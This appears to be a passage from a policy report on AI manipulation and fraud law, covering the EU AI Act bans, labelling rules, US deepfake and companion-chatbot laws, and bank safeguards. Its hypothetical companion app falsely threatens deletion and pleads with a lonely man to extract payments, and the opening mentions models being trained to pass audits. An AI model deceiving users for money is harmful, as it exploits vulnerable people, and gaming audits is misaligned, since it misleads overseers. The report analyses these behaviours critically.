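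An audit's results depend heavily on its questions, as the conflicting audits of Russian disinformation in chatbots' answers showed. Auditors should therefore publish their methods but keep some questions secret so that companies can't train their models to pass. Anthropic has published the method and data for its test of political even-handedness, so others can repeat it.

An audit reduces harm only if someone fixes the problems it finds. Repeating the audit a few months later, with new questions of the same kind, would show whether the company had fixed them.

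### The European ban

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

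Suppose a divorced man of 58 talks to a companion app every night. The companion says that it loves him and that the company will delete it unless he buys a more expensive plan, which is untrue. It makes similar pleas for a year, and he spends €6,000, most of his savings. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, which don't bind courts, a regulator using the first ban would have to prove four things:

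1. The company put an AI system on the European market, or used one there. Selling the app in Spain would be enough.
2. The system used a prohibited technique. The threat of deletion is false, so it is deceptive. Pleading can also count as manipulative even if the man knows what the app is doing, provided that he can't resist it. Nobody has to have intended the manipulation, so the company can't escape just by showing that the model learned it in training.
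3. The technique appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and led him to pay when he otherwise wouldn't have. The company's records might show this, for instance if users who received the plea bought the plan far more often than users who saw only a price list.
4. The result was significant harm, or was reasonably likely to be. Regulators consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Losing most of his savings would probably qualify, but a single payment of €15 probably wouldn't.

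The regulator would also need to show a plausible causal link between the technique, the payments and the harm. The company could argue that his divorce explains his spending, or that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such behaviour.

Many complaints would probably fail the fourth requirement. Under the guidelines, the ban could cover, for example, a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour. It does not cover an app that is merely human-like and engaging, and is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

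The second ban wouldn't cover the man's loneliness, because the Commission says that anyone can be lonely. If the app had exploited a cognitive disability or heavy debts, that ban might apply, and the regulator wouldn't have to prove that the app impaired his ability to make an informed decision. The law protects some groups more than others, although a lonely man with no disability may be just as susceptible to this app.

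European consumer law offers an easier route because it has no threshold of significant harm. A regulator needs to show only that a misleading or aggressive practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy. The false threat of deletion could therefore break the law even if he paid only €15. The law also covers accurate information that a company presents deceptively, so it could apply to the payday loan that looked cheaper than a credit union's.

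Neither route suits a manipulated voter. Consumer law covers purchases, and a changed vote rarely causes the voter physical, psychological or financial harm.

Regulators have been able to enforce the AI Act's bans since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that, a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. It is too early to say whether the bans deter anyone.

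### European rules on labels and political ads

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed parts of the AI Act's timetable, but the main labelling duties still took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, and organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. AI systems must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video they generate. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

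The experiments suggest that the chatbot rule will do little to reduce political persuasion. It could help people who don't realise they are talking to a machine, although criminals who use chatbots for romance fraud are unlikely to obey it.

Separate European rules require political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to target people must also explain how they chose those people. These rules don't govern chatbots, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* treats them as a better model than an AI label because they reveal who is trying to persuade whom. Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply with the rules.

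### American law

In the United States, 26 states had laws on election deepfakes in 2026, up from five in 2023, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that is sceptical of such laws. Most require a label. The institute says these laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they deter people.

California went further and banned some deceptive election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement using an imitation of her voice, challenged the ban. In August 2025 a federal judge struck it down for violating the First Amendment right to free speech. The law allowed labelled parody, but the judge had earlier noted that the required label would fill the screen in a video like Kohls's. He also struck down a related law that required platforms to remove deepfakes, because it conflicted with federal protections for websites that carry other people's posts.

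Most state labelling laws have not faced a court challenge. R Street would rather have other people rebut fakes, but a rebuttal can arrive after people have voted.

New York and California have laws aimed at companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they aren't talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. California's law took effect in January 2026 and also requires a crisis procedure. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know are minors to take a break, and they must take steps to keep sexual content from them. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

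Repeated reminders would have addressed one problem in Thongbue Wongbandue's case, where the notice that he was talking to AI soon scrolled off the screen. But most users already know they are talking to AI, and neither state's law stops a companion chatbot from pleading with an adult who wants to leave.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they assess their companion chatbots' effects on children. According to CBS News, the agency confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer-protection law. Neither inquiry is a finding of wrongdoing, but the agency can use such demands to uncover internal tests that outside researchers never see.

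### Stopping the payment

Banks can block a suspicious payment without knowing whether the scammer used AI, as the bank of one volunteer in the phishing study had done.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to stop such payments. American banks generally don't have to refund transfers that customers authorised themselves, but American brokers can temporarily hold a withdrawal if they suspect that someone is exploiting a customer aged 65 or over.

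Criminals respond by using payment methods with fewer checks, such as the bitcoin terminal in the Perkin case. Some American states now limit each person's daily deposits at these terminals, which gives families more time to discover the fraud.

American phone companies have to check whether callers are entitled to use the numbers they display. The check can't detect a cloned voice, and it depends on the company doing it properly. The company that carried the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire had given them the highest level of verification.

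Australia's falling scam losses are the most encouraging sign, because banks, phone companies and a new national centre were working together to block scams during those years. But these measures weren't tested in a randomized trial, and changes in how people report fraud could explain some of the fall.

Families can check whether an emergency call really comes from a relative. The FBI recommends agreeing on a secret word that a relative can use in an emergency. Families can also hang up and call the relative's usual number. Both methods work however convincing the cloned voice is, but a frightened parent has to remember to use them.
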